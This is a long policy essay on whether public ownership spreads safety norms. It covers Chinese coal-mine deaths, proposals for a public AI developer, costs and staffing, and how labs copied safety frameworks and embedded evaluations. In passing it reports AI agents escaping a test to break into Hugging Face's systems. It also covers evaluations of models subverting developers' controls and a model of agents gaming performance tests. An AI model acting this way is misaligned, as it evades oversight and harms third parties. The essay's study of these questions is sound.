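Death rates in China's coal mines seem at first to strongly support public ownership. Wang's *Regulating Death at Coalmines* compares state mines with township and village mines, which multiplied after Beijing relaxed its controls in 1983. Between 4,000 and 5,000 miners a year died in township and village mines in the 1990s. These mines had almost ten times as many deaths per ton of coal as state mines. *Analysis of embedded non-safety regulation games* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2017) also found a much worse safety record at township and village mines between 1980 and 2014.

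Ownership is only one difference between the two groups. Many of the small mines had fewer than ten workers, and safety equipment has large fixed costs. If a ventilation and gas-monitoring system costs 1 million yuan a year, it adds 1 yuan per ton at a mine that produces a million tons and 100 yuan at one that produces ten thousand. The label is also misleading, because townships and villages, which are public bodies, owned some of the small mines, while individuals owned many of the others. The comparison is therefore largely between big mines and small ones.

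Changes within the state mines over time are more useful evidence, because the owner stayed the same while its demands and budgets changed. In the early years of the People's Republic, about 700 miners a year died in state mines. During the Great Leap Forward, the campaign for rapid industrial growth, coal output doubled in 1959 and rose another 37 percent in 1960. Deaths reached 5,098 in 1959 and 6,036 in 1960. Wang attributes the deaths to local governments that hurriedly opened new mines with little thought for safety.

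Conditions improved when the state paid for safety directly. Between 1981 and 1985 it spent 1.15 billion yuan on safety equipment, and yearly deaths at the largest state mines fell from 2,183 in 1979 to 978 in 1990. After 1988 the government replaced this money with a charge of 0.5 to 1 yuan on each ton of coal, part of which mines had to reserve for safety. The charge worked for a few years while the government controlled the coal price and the funds. Then the government freed prices, coal prices fell, and loss-making mines looked for savings. Between 1996 and 2000 they should have invested about 840 million yuan a year in preventing gas, dust and similar hazards, but they spent less than half.

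Many state mines also hired managers on short contracts that rewarded them for profit. These managers had the same reason as a private owner to cut corners. They also had little reason to stop work for repairs, since both the benefits of a repair and the consequences of skipping it would come after they left.

The regulators also had conflicting interests. County and township governments were supposed to enforce safety rules, but many relied on taxes from the mines to pay their salaries, and some officials secretly sat on company boards. In March 1998 Beijing handed its largest mines to the provinces, and in February 2001 it took back control of safety supervision. Wang's figures for the whole industry show 5.02 deaths per million tons in 1998, 5.86 in 2000 and 4.64 in 2002. That pattern fits the idea that local control made mines more dangerous, but coal prices also slumped in those years,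 leaving mines less money to spend on safety.

The later improvement was much larger. Hou, a reporter for the news site Jiemian, reports about 7,000 coal-mining deaths in 2002 and 245 in 2022. Wright (2021), in *The Political Economy of China's Dramatically Improved Coal Safety Record*, credits economic development, changes in the labour market and the industry's better finances, but thinks that government policy was central to how quickly safety improved. *Uncovering coal mining accident coverups* (2022) disputes the official account and finds that mines deliberately compromise safety measures. Both could be right, because even if mines hid half of the deaths in 2022, the true number would be 490, still 93 percent lower than in 2002. Old pressures remain, though. Hou reports that some provinces have pushed mines to keep up supplies, and in February 2023 the collapse of an opencast mine killed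 53 people.

### What a public firm needs before others can copy it

A government that wants its firm to set a safety norm first needs a regulator that doesn't depend on the firm. The regulator should have its own budget and answer to different officials from those who set the firm's output. Chinese townships, by contrast, relied on income from the mines they inspected. Legal separation alone doesn't guarantee independence. The EPA and state agencies don't run city power plants, yet they fined public violators less often than private ones.

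The regulator also needs a penalty that the firm's managers will feel. They can pass a fine on to customers or taxpayers, but not a dismissal, a lost bonus or an order to stop work until they have fixed the fault. An order to stop is easier to use against a public firm with private competitors than against a town's only water supplier, because the firm's customers can go elsewhere while it is closed. In this respect a public firm that shares its market is a better candidate for setting a safety standard than a monopoly such as the TVA.

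Outsiders also need to see what goes wrong. Because accidents are rare, the firm should publish its near misses and lapses, such as skipped patrols or an eroding dike, and what it did about them. Someone outside management should investigate serious accidents and publish the findings, because the TVA's own lawyers oversaw a study of Kingston that left out the managers' part in the accident.

Publishing safety data can also make an honest firm look less safe than it is. If the public firm reports forty near misses a year and a private rival reports four, the rival may be safer or may be underreporting. American water regulators have a milder version of this problem. A 2011 federal audit found that states were reporting fewer violations to the EPA than had occurred. Published safety figures are useful for comparison only if both firms must report the same events and inspectors check a sample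 of their records.

Funding for safety should not depend on output. Under China's charge of up to 1 yuan per ton, a mine that normally produced a million tons a year could lose up to 250,000 yuan of safety funding if it closed for three months to repair its ventilation, when it needed the money most. A legislature could instead give the firm a fixed sum for several years, or collect a levy from every company in the industry. A sum fixed for several years is safer than annual funding, which lawmakers may be tempted to cut after a long period without accidents.

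Such a budget could make it harder for the public firm to persuade private ones. They could object, as the power companies objected to the TVA's taxes and interest, that anybody can afford safeguards when the public pays for them. The public firm could answer them only by publishing the full cost of each safeguard, including the capital it tied up and the output lost while engineers installed it.

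## Proposals for a publicly owned AI developer

Since 2023 several writers, most of them American, have proposed that a government build and run its own AI developer. It would be an alternative to private frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which train models at or near the highest current capability. Most of the writers expect a public developer to change how the private ones behave as well as serve its own users, much as Roosevelt expected of his river projects. They disagree about who should own it and which standard it should set, and few estimate its cost.

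### The AI public option

The security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders have returned to the idea most often. They set out their first version in *On the Need for an AI Public Option*, an essay published on Schneier's website in June 2023. Training a competitive large language model, the kind of software behind ChatGPT, then cost more than $100 million in computing. Schneier and Sanders argued that governments could afford this as well as big companies could. Under their plan, federal agencies would house the experts and direct the work, while private firms would continue to make chips, run data centres and sell applications.

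The proposers claimed that the main benefit was access, since any small business or charity could build on a public model. They admitted that political constraints and a lack of competition might make it worse than private models, but thought that wider access would make up for this. They considered having the government license private models instead, but rejected this because a licence would not let the public see or control how a company trained its model.

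*How public AI can strengthen democracy* (Sanders, Schneier and Eisen, 2024) proposes that Congress create a federal agency called the Centers for AI Services, named after the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, which run public health insurance. It would be about the size of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which had 3,400 staff and a budget of $1.65 billion in 2023. OpenAI had fewer than 800 employees at the time. The agency would train general models and sell access to them at a reasonable cost, and might offer a simple chatbot. It would serve as a yardstick because companies would have to match or beat its "baseline of price, quality, and ethical development practices". Those practices included training only on public-domain, licensed or volunteered data, and following American labour law when employing people to rate a model's answers.

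By June 2026, Sanders and Schneier had shifted their emphasis away from price. In *Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026), they proposed that federal or state governments set up public institutions to develop and operate models under democratic control. Private products would have to "meet or exceed" the public baseline to win business. The essay gives no budget. Its example of a good baseline is a Swiss model, which they praise for its transparency, energy supply and respect for copyright.

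Two months later, the same writers weakened the case for a price baseline in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (Schneier and Sanders 2026). They describe the best models as near-identical commodities whose prices are held down by open-source and Chinese developers, which give away models only a few months behind. If that is right, a cheap public model would add little pressure on private companies. It would have to set a baseline for transparency or data practices instead, and those would win business only from customers who can see the difference and care about it.

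The August essay also proposes another way to create the public developer. If OpenAI and Anthropic fail in the stock market, the government would take them over and split each in two. Congress would oversee the research side as it does the national laboratories. Local or regional public bodies would run the data centres like water or power utilities, with strict rules on what they could charge. The models would carry no advertising, and the laboratories would stop pursuing artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could replace people across most kinds of work.

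Of these plans, only this one would have the government start with a frontier developer instead of building one. It depends on a collapse that hasn't happened. According to Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, Anthropic was preparing in the autumn of 2026 to raise more than $100 billion from investors at a valuation near $2 trillion.

### Other designs

Vincent, Bau and colleagues (2023) gave an early academic definition of public AI in *An Alternative to Regulation*, describing it as publicly accessible models that governments or other public bodies fund, provide and govern. It could be a single public service, a national agency like a health service, or a set of library-like organisations that help people use many different models. They set no budget but expected a successful national project to be far larger than any public funding proposal then under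 discussion.

They expected the public service to set a minimum standard, so that a company that dominated a country's market could not overcharge or neglect its users. But they warned that public AI must be "good, or at least competitive with private options, or risk irrelevance". Even an unpopular model would be of some use, because officials who had built one would know more about the companies they regulate. Reformers had hoped for a similar benefit from the TVA.

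The Public AI Network (2024), a group that campaigns for such projects, published a longer plan, hosted by the advocacy group Public Knowledge. It covers projects from public datasets to complete public utilities. All would be free or sold at cost, under the public's ultimate control, and permanently funded so that no private owner could later close them off. Public builders would also develop high standards for safe design, which other developers could adopt or governments could make compulsory, though only compulsory standards would bind rivals that had no reason to follow them.

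In *The National Security Case for Public AI* (September 2024), the law professor Ganesh Sitaraman and the former White House official Alex Pascal argue that the federal government should own data centres and cloud services, train models on them and hire its own experts, while regulating private AI companies like utilities. They say the public models would put pressure on private companies even if only government agencies could use them. A contractor that charged too much would know that the government could do the work itself. This is the same kind of threat as Roosevelt's birch rod, and it works only if the public developer is good enough to make it believable.

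Sitaraman and Pascal also make the fullest argument about safety. They argue that research on AI safety benefits everyone, so private companies spend too little on it. To do that research at the frontier, the government needs its own models for public employees and independent researchers to test. If a model turned out to be dangerous, they would rather accountable officials encountered it first, in a classified facility. They note that the government has long handled nuclear weapons and disease samples, and say it is generally quite good at keeping such things secure. The TVA's record at Browns Ferry and Kingston is a reason not to take this for granted.

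Secrecy would also limit what others could learn from the public developer. Vincent and colleagues admit that transparency can conflict with safety and suggest public audits as a compromise, in which auditors would see more than the public.

The best-known recent proposal, and the vaguest, came from the New York Times columnist Ezra Klein, who suggested on 31 May 2026 that perhaps there should be at least one frontier-level model under direct public control. *There's something else we should be worrying about*, the syndicated text of his column, names no agency, budget or standard, and Klein calls his agenda the "barest sketch". His more practical ideas are for the government to buy computing power for universities and public agencies, and to guarantee a market for useful inventions such as drugs for rare diseases. His main concern is getting AI to work on public problems, not disciplining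 private companies.

### Apertus and other public models

The Swiss model that Sanders and Schneier praise is Apertus. Two public universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, released it in September 2025 with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre. They trained it on Alps, the centre's existing public supercomputer. Apertus comes in two sizes, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns). Its training text contained about 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) in more than 1,000 languages.

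A common rule of thumb allows six arithmetic operations for each parameter and token, which gives the larger model's training as

*6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion = 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations*

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general model poses a "systemic risk" once its training has used more than 10²⁵ operations. Apertus is below that threshold, while outside estimates indicate that OpenAI's GPT-4 passed it in 2023. Training computation is only a rough guide to ability, since methods improve, but Sanders and Schneier also write that Apertus "doesn't seriously compete" with the latest OpenAI and Anthropic models on performance tests.

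The Swiss model's strength is in how its developers made it. They used openly available text and excluded websites whose owners had opted out of AI crawling, even when the text dated from before the opt-out. Models are normally trained to predict every token in a passage, but the Swiss team left some tokens out of this exercise, which makes it harder for the model to memorise a passage and repeat it word for word. They published the model, the training code and the means of rebuilding the dataset under a licence that permits commercial use. Swisscom, a majority state-owned telecoms company, offers the model to business customers.

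Apertus therefore shows that a developer can honour such objections and publish its methods. A private company could still call the comparison unfair, as the power companies did with the TVA, because its own models are far more capable. Apertus also had much less computing power, so its results don't show how much of the gap comes from the data rules. Its Swiss developers could measure this by training the same small model twice, once with the excluded websites and once without, and publishing the difference in test scores.

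Schneier and Sanders also list Spain and Singapore among the countries with public AI laboratories. The Barcelona Supercomputing Center has trained ALIA, a model with 40 billion parameters, for Spanish and the country's other languages. Singapore's SEA-LION serves the languages of South-East Asia, and its recent versions adapt models released by companies such as Google. Taiwan's government had put more than $7 million into its own model by early 2024, according to Sanders, Schneier and Eisen, to counter models from mainland China. Abu Dhabi's state-funded Technology Innovation Institute introduced Falcon 180B in 2023, with two and a half times as many parameters as the larger Apertus. Most of these projects aim to serve languages that American companies neglect, which a model can do well even if it is years behind the most advanced ones.

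A public developer might catch up more cheaply by using Singapore's method. If free models really are only a few months behind the best private ones, a government could start with one and spend its money on adapting it and offering it to the public. Vincent and colleagues allow for this. But the government would then know little about the data and methods behind the original model, so it could set a standard for price or access, though not for copyright.

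Other governments are paying for infrastructure without becoming developers themselves. *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* (Kalash, 2026) describes European computing centres called AI factories and an Indian programme that gives domestic companies public money and access to computers. In 2024, Sitaraman and Pascal counted three federal efforts in the United States and found that all of them depended on private companies. The National AI Research Resource, for instance, gave researchers computing time that the dominant AI firms had contributed.

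### The gap in money

Common Dreams, relaying press reports, puts Anthropic's commitments for computing infrastructure at no less than $518 billion over the coming decade, about 80 percent of which it cannot cancel. That averages $51.8 billion a year, or about $142 million a day. The table shows how long the public sums in these proposals would last at that rate:

| Public money | Amount | Time at Anthropic's average rate |
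|---|---|---|
| Taiwan's model, by early 2024 | $7 million | just over an hour |
| US Department of Energy's AI initiative, 2025 budget request | $455 million | 3 days |
| Centers for AI Services, at NIST's 2023 budget | $1.65 billion a year | 12 days |
| Computing and data for researchers, as a congressional task force recommended in 2023 | $2.6 billion | 18 days |

The comparison exaggerates the gap, because a large part of Anthropic's computing will serve paying customers, and the spending will probably start lower and rise. It also relies on one company's plan, as reported in an opinion article. Even so, an agency with a budget like NIST's could not both build a frontier model in 2026 and run it for the public. Sanders and colleagues called their agency a "drop in the bucket" of the federal budget, but an agency that matched Anthropic's average annual spending would cost about a quarter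 of what Congress spends each year on research and development, which Schneier and Sanders put at $200 billion.

How much the gap matters depends on the standard the government wants to set. A developer that only wants to demonstrate transparency or fair use of data can train a modest model on an existing supercomputer, as the Swiss did. One that wants to hold down prices has to serve customers, and its net costs grow with each customer unless fees cover the cost of service. Setting a standard for the most dangerous models would be the most expensive of the three, because the developer would have to build models capable enough to be dangerous.

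### Public shares in private companies

Government shareholding would be cheaper to arrange, but it is a different policy. At the start of June 2026 Senator Sanders announced a bill for a sovereign wealth fund, a state-owned investment fund, that would take half the stock of the largest AI companies through a one-time tax. The government could then use its votes and board seats to block harmful decisions. Kalash writes that OpenAI has reportedly discussed giving the government 5 percent. Nathan Sanders and Schneier object that a state that profits from a rising share price has a reason to remove regulations and suppress competitors. If the government held 5 percent of a company worth $2 trillion, a safety rule that cut the share price by a tenth would cost the fund $10 billion. Kalash would have an independent fund hold the shares without votes, which reduces the conflict of interest but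 gives up the control the senator wants. Nathan Sanders and Schneier prefer to tax the companies, and they cite Norway, whose dependence on oil companies has held back its climate policy. But much of Norway's oil income comes from taxes, so taxing an industry can also make a state dependent on it. A public developer would not remove the conflict either, because the government would be regulating its own laboratory, and American regulators fined public polluters less often than private ones.

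### Staff and pay

Glenn Lockwood, who works in AI infrastructure and has worked in government supercomputing, thinks staff would be the hardest thing for a public AI developer to get. His *A critique of the call for public AI* (Lockwood, 2024) responds to a paper by Sitaraman and Pascal, who expect public employees to cost less because they believe in the mission. Lockwood calls this claim "patently absurd", though he says he believes in the mission more than most people at big technology companies do. Experts will leave for private companies, he says, unless the government offers competitive pay, a clear mission and a workplace that supports its best performers.

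If the NIST-sized agency's 3,400 staff cost an average of $200,000 each, a little more than the top of the general civil-service pay scale, they would take $680 million of the $1.65 billion. That would leave $970 million for everything else, including computers, which is about a week of Anthropic's average commitment. If the agency instead hired 1,000 people at $1 million each to compete with private employers, it would have $650 million left. Either way, it would have too little money for a frontier laboratory.

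Schneier and Sanders accept the point about pay. Staff at their nationalised laboratories would earn civil-service salaries, and those who objected could leave for any remaining private laboratory that could still afford to pay them more. That is a reasonable answer after a crash, but it does not help a public developer that has to recruit while private companies are flourishing.

Lockwood's other main point suggests a better answer. He says that critics of private industry ignore arrangements that already work, such as Oak Ridge National Laboratory, which the Department of Energy owns and the contractor UT-Battelle runs. Contractors' employees are not civil servants, so such a laboratory can pay them more. Sitaraman and Pascal distrust contractors because they think outsourcing makes the government lose knowledge. But to show what a safe laboratory looks like, a government needs to own the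 models and set the rules, and it could do both while a contractor employed the scientists.

Lockwood also disputed in 2024 that the AI industry lacks competition, citing the many people in it who work more than 60 hours a week. Schneier and Sanders's later description of models as commodities fits his view. If the industry is already competitive, a public firm has less to correct.

### Competence and control

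Other critics doubt that a government could do the work. In a reply to Klein, the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *The government has no business in AI* predicts that a government model would be obsolete before it was finished. The institute, which campaigns against regulation, cites the failed launch of Healthcare.gov, the government's health-insurance website, and the billions the tax service has needed to update its old software. It adds that the government would have to outbid trillion-dollar companies for scarce engineers and chips, and that legislators would fight over where to put the data centres.

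Sitaraman and Pascal draw the opposite conclusion from Healthcare.gov. They see it as a reason for the government to hire its own engineers, because contractors built the site. Both readings have some merit, since the contractors worked for a federal agency that managed them badly, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services. The proposed Centers for AI Services is modeled on that agency.

Sanders and colleagues point to the space telescopes, nuclear weapons and particle colliders that federal agencies already run. They admit that the Webb space telescope cost billions more than planned and came years late, but argue that patient public funding can sustain a project through failures that would lead a company to give up. This argument works for a telescope, which is still useful if it arrives late. A language model loses its value within months, as Schneier and Sanders say of private ones,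 so delay would hurt a public AI developer more than it hurts most public science. The objection that local politics would hinder a public developer's data centres is weaker, because private companies face the same problem. Klein notes that data centres are so unpopular that some places have banned them.

In the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the policy analyst Adam Thierer opposes both outright nationalisation and government shareholdings, and is concerned more with the government's power than with its competence. He argues that officials would end up deciding which firms and technical approaches survive, a job that competition does better, and that government control of information technology threatens free speech. He would deal with AI's risks through broad taxes or rules that apply to everyone.

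His argument counts against Senator Sanders's fund and against the August plan to take over failed laboratories. It has less force against a public option that leaves private companies alone, because customers who disliked the government's model could ignore it. Nathan Sanders and Schneier say they do not want to eliminate or seize corporate AI, and their preference for taxes over shares is close to Thierer's.

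Political control remains a danger even if private companies survive. A president could order changes to a public model that schools and government offices depended on. Sitaraman and Pascal acknowledge that the American government has spied on civil-rights leaders, and they ask for strict privacy rules and independent oversight. Sanders, Schneier and Eisen say nobody should be able to uproot such a technology every four to eight years, but do not say what would prevent it. A fixed term for the agency's director, a budget set several years ahead and a public record of every change to the model would make interference harder, though Congress could repeal any of them.

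## Whether private AI developers would match a public developer's safety norms

No government runs a frontier AI laboratory, so nobody has directly tested whether private developers would copy a public developer's safety norms. The closest test is Anthropic, a private company founded with safety as its mission, which has tried since 2023 to set norms for its competitors by adopting them first. A public developer would be in a similar position, except that its owner can also pass laws and does not need investors.

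### How safety frameworks spread

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 and described it as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. If a model could help somebody make a biological weapon, for example, the company would have to protect it against misuse and theft or stop training or deploying it. The policy was the first safety framework, meaning a published policy that ties a developer's safeguards to the dangerous capabilities of its models. Anthropic's later review, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, describes the earlier hope that rivals would introduce similar policies in a "race to the top".

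Anthropic's rivals adopted safety frameworks similar to its own. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. *We read every lab's safety plan so you don't have to*, a comparison of the three companies' 2025 versions, finds that they share a basic structure, in which each company watches for certain dangerous abilities and sets thresholds at which it will add safeguards. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, counts 11 companies besides Anthropic that have adopted such frameworks.

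Other developers responded to governments as well as to Anthropic's example. The British government asked leading developers to publish their safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023, and at a second summit in Seoul the following May, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks. OpenAI and Google DeepMind might have written similar policies without Anthropic's example, though perhaps later and in a different form.

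A company can write a safety framework with a few months of staff time, but following it can mean giving up a product launch. The evidence that companies copied each other is weaker for following frameworks than for writing them. In May 2025 Anthropic applied its stricter protections against biological weapons to a new model, and OpenAI did much the same in July. But their models were reaching similar abilities at about the same time, so each may have been following its own policy.

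OpenAI and Anthropic also left themselves room to change their promises depending on what other developers did. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its framework that let it adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment and check that the adjustment did not meaningfully add to the danger. Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, points out in a personal post also called *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company had always said it might revise its key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones.

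Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive as saying that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The new policy relies more on public risk reports and plans for improving safeguards. GovAI thought it better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to maintain promises it would not follow, but worried that rivals would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz was more critical, writing in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic was no longer committed to holding back a potentially unsafe model if someone else had released one first.

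So eleven companies copied the document, but the pause, its most expensive promise, failed to spread far enough for even Anthropic to keep it.

By then legislators had taken up the idea. California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a framework and follow it, and New York has passed a similar law, the RAISE Act. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a scorecard from a group that campaigns on AI risk, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. The timing suggests that law drove these later improvements more than imitation did. The scorecard also found that the frameworks had "weak teeth", since they sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who decides. The laws leave much of this to the companies. The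 largest fine under the California law is $1 million per violation, about what Anthropic plans to spend on computing every ten minutes, on average.

### The promise to let evaluators inside

A second norm, giving independent evaluators roughly the access of an employee, spread faster. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from the test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to giving evaluators that access, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same that day.

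Both companies already used outside testers. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) had described that company's arrangements ten months earlier. Embedded evaluators can see much more than these testers. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) explains that embedded evaluators can observe a model during training, follow the decisions about it and question the staff.

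Amodei had said that evaluators should publish their main findings "without editorial control". But in negotiations over the terms, Anthropic and OpenAI were both still seeking strict control over publication on 5 October, according to *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, a Reuters story in The Indian Express. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and it seems to have softened its position within days.

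On 15 October Anthropic announced that six people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, had started work inside the company. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that they have offices, company computers and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged documents or the design of the models. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto METR's findings, and METR can publicly object to redactions. Other evaluators have less favourable terms. For example, SecureBio, which is reviewing the company's assessment of biological and chemical risks, needs approval to publish.

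OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It chose four organisations and gave each a defined task:

| Evaluator | Task at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert their developers' controls, and whether OpenAI would notice |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, and its monitoring |
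| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests work |
| Goodfire | Analysis of models' internal workings during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

These investigations are serious but narrower than what Altman promised. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, as saying that only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee the company has not pre-approved. OpenAI responds that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. Tomek Korbak, one of three safety employees OpenAI had fired, called Altman's original promise an "awkward overpromise".

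The pilots were also short. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working for four months, which would end around March 2027 if the work began when it was announced. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot. By December 2026, OpenAI had therefore matched the idea of Anthropic's programme but only part of its substance.

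It is hard to know how much of even this was imitation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, credits OpenAI with acting when nobody was forcing it to. But both companies had signed a voluntary accord at the White House in September that included outside assessment, and OpenAI cited the accord when it announced the programme. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* adds that California sued OpenAI that week over the Hugging Face break-in and other incidents. These circumstances gave OpenAI reasons to invite inspectors regardless of what its rivals did.

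### Comparing the cost of safety

A public developer could publish what its safeguards cost, which no private framework includes. When a company says a month of testing would be ruinous, legislators have no independent figure to check the claim against.

The figures would be useful only if the public developer's models were about as capable as private ones. A weak model needs little protection, because a thief or a terrorist gains little from it. Apertus, the Swiss public model, could show the cost of respecting copyright but not the cost of guarding a model that can break into other companies' computers.

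Some costs would also be as hard to divide between safety and commercial purposes as the cost of a TVA dam was to divide among its uses. Security protects the public from criminals who would misuse a stolen model and the developer from competitors who would copy it. Suppose a laboratory spends $200 million a year on security and would spend $120 million of that anyway to protect its trade secrets. The extra cost of safety is $80 million, but a company that wanted safety to look expensive could report the full $200 million. The public developer could publish both figures and explain how it calculated the smaller one.

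Delay is probably the largest cost of testing and the easiest to misreport. Suppose testing takes 40 days, but 25 of them overlap with other work required before launch, so testing delays the launch by 15 days. If a private company would earn $10 million a day from the new model, the delay costs it $150 million, on top of perhaps $30 million for the tests. A public developer with few paying customers would lose almost nothing by waiting and might report only the $30 million. Private companies would rightly object that this figure understates their costs. The public developer would do better to report the delay in days, so that anyone could multiply it by a company's daily revenue from the model.

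Safety results, like costs, need a common form if they are to be compared. Each developer currently names and sets its own danger thresholds, and evaluators examine different things at different companies. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators instead try to verify or refute specific safety claims and publish what they find. One claim in Apollo's work at OpenAI is that models have not tried to subvert the company's controls during internal use. If the same evaluators checked that claim at a public laboratory, readers could compare the results.

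### Would customers reward a safer model?

Competition could move private developers toward a public developer's safety norms only if the public model were good enough to take their customers and those customers cared about safety. Two papers from late 2026 model market incentives for AI safety. Neither includes a public firm, but both can help predict what one would do.

In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) considers one company that supplies a language model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use it as a chatbot. The chatbot saves the agencies money, but it sometimes gives bad legal advice or insults a customer, and the agency bears the cost. The supplier first decides how much safety training to give the model. It then negotiates a fee with each agency, and each agency can add its own training before they compete for travellers.

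Tsoy finds that the agencies generally spend more on safety than would be best for the industry's combined profit, because having fewer accidents lowers an agency's costs and lets it take business from the others. But the supplier may spend too little, because its training helps every agency and its fees recover only part of the benefit.

Suppose there are eight agencies, and each wants its chatbot to have 10 units of safety training. The supplier's training is less suited to each agency's business, so *n* units of it are worth only √*n* to an agency. Every √*n* units that the supplier provides are units that the agency need not buy. If a unit costs $1 for everyone and the supplier recovers half of what the agencies save, then

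*supplier's gain = ½ × 8 × √n − n*

This is highest when the supplier buys 4 units, which are worth 2 to each agency, so each agency adds the other 8. A public supplier that counted everything the agencies saved would buy 16 units, worth 4 to each agency, and each would add 6. Total spending would fall by $4, but each chatbot would still have 10 units. The public supplier would make travellers safer only if it provided more than the agencies wanted in the first place.

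The same arithmetic suggests that if a public competitor took two of the eight agencies, the private supplier would cut its training from 4 units to 2.25, because fewer customers would benefit from it. The remaining agencies would make up the difference themselves. The private firm in the earlier safety example also cut back when it lost buyers, but its remaining buyers could not make up the difference.

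In Tsoy's example, travel agencies care about safety because accidents cost them money. Tsoy leaves out catastrophic risks. Most of the harm from these would fall on people who never dealt with the agency, so the agency has no reason to count it. Competition from a safer public model might therefore reduce insults and bad advice but do little about the catastrophic risks that safety frameworks address.

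*AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) studies a more general kind of harm. Firms give computing capacity to AI agents, which divide it between useful work and an unauthorised task, such as passing a performance test without solving the problem behind it. The agent is built to value both the firm's profit and its own score on the unauthorised task. The owner knows this but cannot control how the agent uses the capacity. The more capacity agents divert across the economy, the higher the chance of a disaster that destroys part of everyone's output.

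Market prices restrain the agents to some extent. Suppose a unit of useful work adds $2 to profit, and the extra score from the last diverted unit is worth *10/(1 + b)* to the agent when it diverts *b* units. The agent stops at 4 units, where the two are equal. If all agents divert a lot, firms have less useful AI and need fewer workers, so wages fall and each remaining unit of useful work becomes more profitable. If it adds $2.50, the agent diverts only 3 units.

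The risk of disaster weakens this restraint. A 10 percent chance of losing half of all output lowers the expected value of the $2 to $1.90, but it doesn't change the score, because an agent keeps credit for tests it has already passed. The agent now diverts about 4.3 units. Enough diversion can make the risk so large that agents keep diverting, and the economy can settle at either a low or a high level of diversion.

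Pinter asked AI models for estimates to help choose plausible numbers, and these estimates led to the low level. They are weak evidence because they are guesses about how AI agents behave, not measurements.

In Pinter's model, owners ignore the common risk because each firm's agents add almost nothing to it. A public firm that cared about everybody's welfare would spend more on checking its agents, which would reduce the risk for the whole economy. Private firms would benefit without paying, so they would have no reason to copy the checks. They might even get slightly worse. When all firms check more, their agents do more useful work, which raises wages and makes that work less profitable. This partly cancels the improvement. A large public firm could have a similar but smaller effect on its rivals. Pinter finds that welfare can rise if all firms together shift some money from AI capacity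 to checking, but one firm's example can't bring that about.

Safety measures such as refusing some requests, monitoring use or checking identity may also put customers off. Similarly, the demanding public schools in the Italian study left private schools to sell an easier diploma. If a public model refused to help with security research that its users considered legitimate, a private developer could attract them by refusing less.

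### Making the standard a condition

The history of safety frameworks suggests that legislators can learn of a norm and impose it on reluctant companies. Anthropic could not make Meta or xAI adopt its idea, but California turned it into a legal duty. Info-Tech Research Group's *Big 5 AI Vendor Roundup* (2026) reports that two members of Congress introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026, a bill that would require safety frameworks and independent audits nationwide. A public developer could supply such a law with details that private companies had left vague, because it would know from its own work which tests were practical and how long they took.

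Governments could also require their suppliers to meet the public developer's standard. If a company earned $200 million a year from a government contract, it would agree to spend $150 million applying the public developer's safeguards to all of its models to keep the contract. But if the contract required safeguards only on the models the government buys, the company could apply them to just those models for perhaps $40 million. The condition should therefore cover everything the company does, including internal testing. The Hugging Face break-in, for example, came from an internal test that included an unreleased model.

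The condition is believable only if officials could use the public model instead, as Sitaraman and Pascal argued about prices. How far behind the public model could be depends on the job. An older model may be enough to sort tax letters, but an intelligence agency would want the best one available and would probably exempt its maker. Keeping a public model near the frontier would cost far more than most of the proposals allow for, so the threat to switch would be weakest against the companies with the most dangerous models.

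A requirement that developers get a licence before training or selling a powerful model would not depend on what the government buys, and it would work without a public developer. A public developer would help mainly by meeting the licence terms itself, which would counter the companies' claim that nobody could.

### Giving away methods and tests

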